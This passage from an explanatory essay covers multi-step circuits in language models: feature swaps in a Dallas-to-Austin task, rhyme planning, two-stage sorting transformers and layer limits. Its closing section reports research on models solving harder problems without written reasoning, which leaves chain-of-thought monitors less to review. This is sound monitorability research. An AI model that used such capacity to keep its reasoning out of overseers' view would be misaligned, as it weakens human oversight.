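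These wrong answers resemble the two halves of additive recall. One group supplies things connected with Texas and the other supplies capitals. "Austin" gets support from both, so the last step may be largely a sum at the output. The step from Dallas to Texas cannot be such a sum, because it has to happen before later steps can use "Texas".

To test that step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, taken from a similar prompt:

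| Features that replaced Texas | Strength relative to their original activity | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 times | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 times | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 times | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 times | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 times | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still contained "Dallas" every time. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce "Constantinople", so later components must be able to take a place from these features and combine it with the request for a capital. The places that are not US states needed much stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because they fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

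The graph also contains a shortcut, a direct connection from the Dallas features to those that promote "Austin". The swaps don't show how much the shortcut normally contributes to the answer. Pushing the Texas features to a negative value removes their support for "Austin" and also pushes against that answer, which could easily overwhelm the shortcut. Setting them to zero and changing nothing else would be a fairer comparison.

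The Texas step is good evidence partly because the cross-layer transcoder's training favours leaving such steps out. As in the XOR network, the training penalty is smaller when one feature replaces two. The transcoder could have learned features that connect particular cities to particular capitals, and the shortcut may be one of these. It learned the Texas features anyway, and the swaps changed the answer in the original model, where the penalty has no influence. The researchers had also chosen and labelled the groups before measuring the effects.

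These results don't show how often models combine two facts rather than recalling the answer directly. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and acknowledge that the selection is biased towards prompts their tools can explain. The Llama and Qwen models in the earlier multi-hop experiments showed no sign of using later layers for questions with more hops, so the Dallas result may not be typical of all models or questions.

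### Planning a rhyme

Some intermediate steps affect text that the model has yet to write. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

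Suppressing the "rabbit" features raised the probability of "habit" as the last word from 19% to 95%. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that after "His hunger was" the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The planned word therefore influences the choice of "like", several words before the rhyme.

This circuit goes from a sound to a candidate word, then to a phrase that can lead up to that word. The intervention on the last word worked only at the line break, so the features there are not just a by-product of a later choice. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

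### A sorting pipeline

In the Dallas case, the "Texas" feature both adds directly to the logit of "Austin" and feeds later features. A stricter criterion for a multi-step circuit is that an intermediate result is no longer needed for the output once the next stage has used it. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found such intermediate results in small transformers that sort numbers.

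Most of their models had two layers, with one attention head in each and no information about token positions. A typical model received 16 different numbers in random order, followed by a separator, and had to output them from smallest to largest. One attention layer is enough for this task, and some models used only one. Removing the later head did not reduce their accuracy. In the other models, which the researchers call two-stage, removing that head reduced the share of fully correct lists to almost zero.

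In a two-stage model, the early head roughly estimates the next number, and the later head seems to use that estimate as an upper limit. If the model has just written 250 and the early head attends to 270, the later head searches mainly between 250 and 270. When the researchers forced the early head to attend to a higher number, the later head usually moved its attention up too, though only to about 300. In ordinary runs, the later head attended most to the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the early head.

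The final residual stream is the sum

$$h = e + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the outputs of the two attention layers, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are those of the two MLPs. The researchers tested which terms the output needs directly in 17 two-stage models. First they deleted $a_1$ as soon as the first MLP had read it. In every model, the top prediction stayed the same in at least 98.5% of cases.

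Next they left $m_1$ in place for the second layer to use and subtracted it just before the output. In 12 of the 17 models, the prediction stayed the same at least 91% of the time, and 97.6% on average. These models need only $e + a_2 + m_2$ at the output. Removing the first attention layer still reduces accuracy to zero, so this layer is essential through its effect on later components, even though it has almost no direct effect on the output. The early head, the first MLP and the later head are three gates in series, since both heads select where to attend by comparing numbers.

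In the other five models, subtracting $m_1$ before the output left only 2 to 47% of predictions unchanged. These models still work in two stages, but the second layer doesn't fully reproduce the information in the first MLP's result, so that result also contributes directly to the output. Four of the five had a vocabulary of 1,024 possible numbers, the largest among the sorting models in this test. In two of these, the later head also read parts of the stream other than $m_1$.

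A two-stage model relies on its later head more for some numbers than for others. When the next number was only 1 higher than the current one, most two-stage models still predicted it correctly without the later head. In these cases, redirecting either head could change the prediction, much as if each contributed separately. When the next number was at least 20 higher, redirecting the early head had almost no effect unless the change passed through the later head.

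This division of work may explain why two-stage models can sort lists longer than those in training, whereas the models that use one layer fail. If a list contains $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With $N = 256$, the average gap is about 15 in a list of 16 numbers and 2 in a list of 128. Longer lists therefore contain more of the small gaps that the early head in a two-stage model handles well.

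Sorting long lists does not necessarily require a two-stage circuit. When each layer had two heads, models that used only one layer also coped with longer lists. In a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, models that used one layer did better on long lists than two-stage models. Slightly changing the starting weights determined which kind of sorting circuit emerged. With equal starting scales for both layers, 26% of models became two-stage. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger raised this to 100%, and making the first layer's 20% larger reduced it to zero. A model can therefore contain a multi-step circuit for a task that a shallower circuit could do.

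### Tasks that need another layer or written steps

For some tasks there is no shallower alternative. Gatmiry and colleagues note that one attention layer without position information cannot sort lists that contain repeated numbers. A pair of lists is enough to prove it for a model that has to handle different lengths:

| List | Written so far | Correct next number | Tokens the model can read |
|---|---|---|---|
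| 3, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | four 3s, one 5, one separator |
| 3, 3, 5 | 3, 3 | 5 | four 3s, one 5, one separator |

In both cases the model reads the same tokens, and the latest one is a 3. Without position information, a single attention layer can respond only to which tokens are present and how many of each. It must therefore give both lists the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. Extra heads or a wider stream would not help.

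A second layer solves the problem. Only numbers after the separator can attend to it, so the first layer can mark which 3s the model has already written. The second layer can then compare the number of marked and unmarked 3s. Position information would also solve the problem, so the proof applies to this architecture and not to language models in general.

For other tasks, no fixed number of layers is enough. Suppose a text describes a long series of swaps among five cups and asks for their final order. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot answer correctly for series of every length, assuming that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If the model writes down the new order after each swap, it only has to apply the next swap to the last order it wrote. The text carries the intermediate result from one pass through the network to the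 next.

The cup result does not establish how many gates a model needs for ten swaps, or whether the model has learned to track cups.

### Harder problems without written reasoning

Recent frontier models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing out intermediate steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models before release. Its researchers conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. This matters for safety because monitors often review the reasoning text that an AI agent writes to plan its actions (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), and they have less to review when a model needs to write less.

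In one test, models had to solve maths problems without showing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested before it could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reasoned better without written steps when their base versions had lower perplexity, meaning those versions predicted text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture also helped.

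These results limit what one can infer from older open models. Most of the evidence that late layers work independently, or that harder problems use no more depth, comes from Llama, Qwen and Pythia models. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, there is no complete internal solution to measure. Flat depth scores on such problems therefore don't show how much depth a model uses when it solves them in a single pass.

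Better performance without written steps still doesn't prove that the circuits are longer. The time a student needs on a problem is a poor measure of how many steps must happen in sequence. A student might spend 40 minutes trying eight methods for five minutes each, whereas a model could try all eight in parallel, using no more gates in series than it would for one. A model that has memorised more facts and methods could also skip steps that a student has to work out. Longer circuits, more parallel computation and more memorisation could each explain lower perplexity.

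According to the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra also differs from the older models in using recurrent depth, which means running the same layers more than once within a pass. OpenAI does not attribute the model's gains when it answers without written reasoning to this or any other architectural change. But a model that runs all of its 50 layers four times can have a chain through 200 layers, so its layer count no longer limits how many gates can act in sequence.
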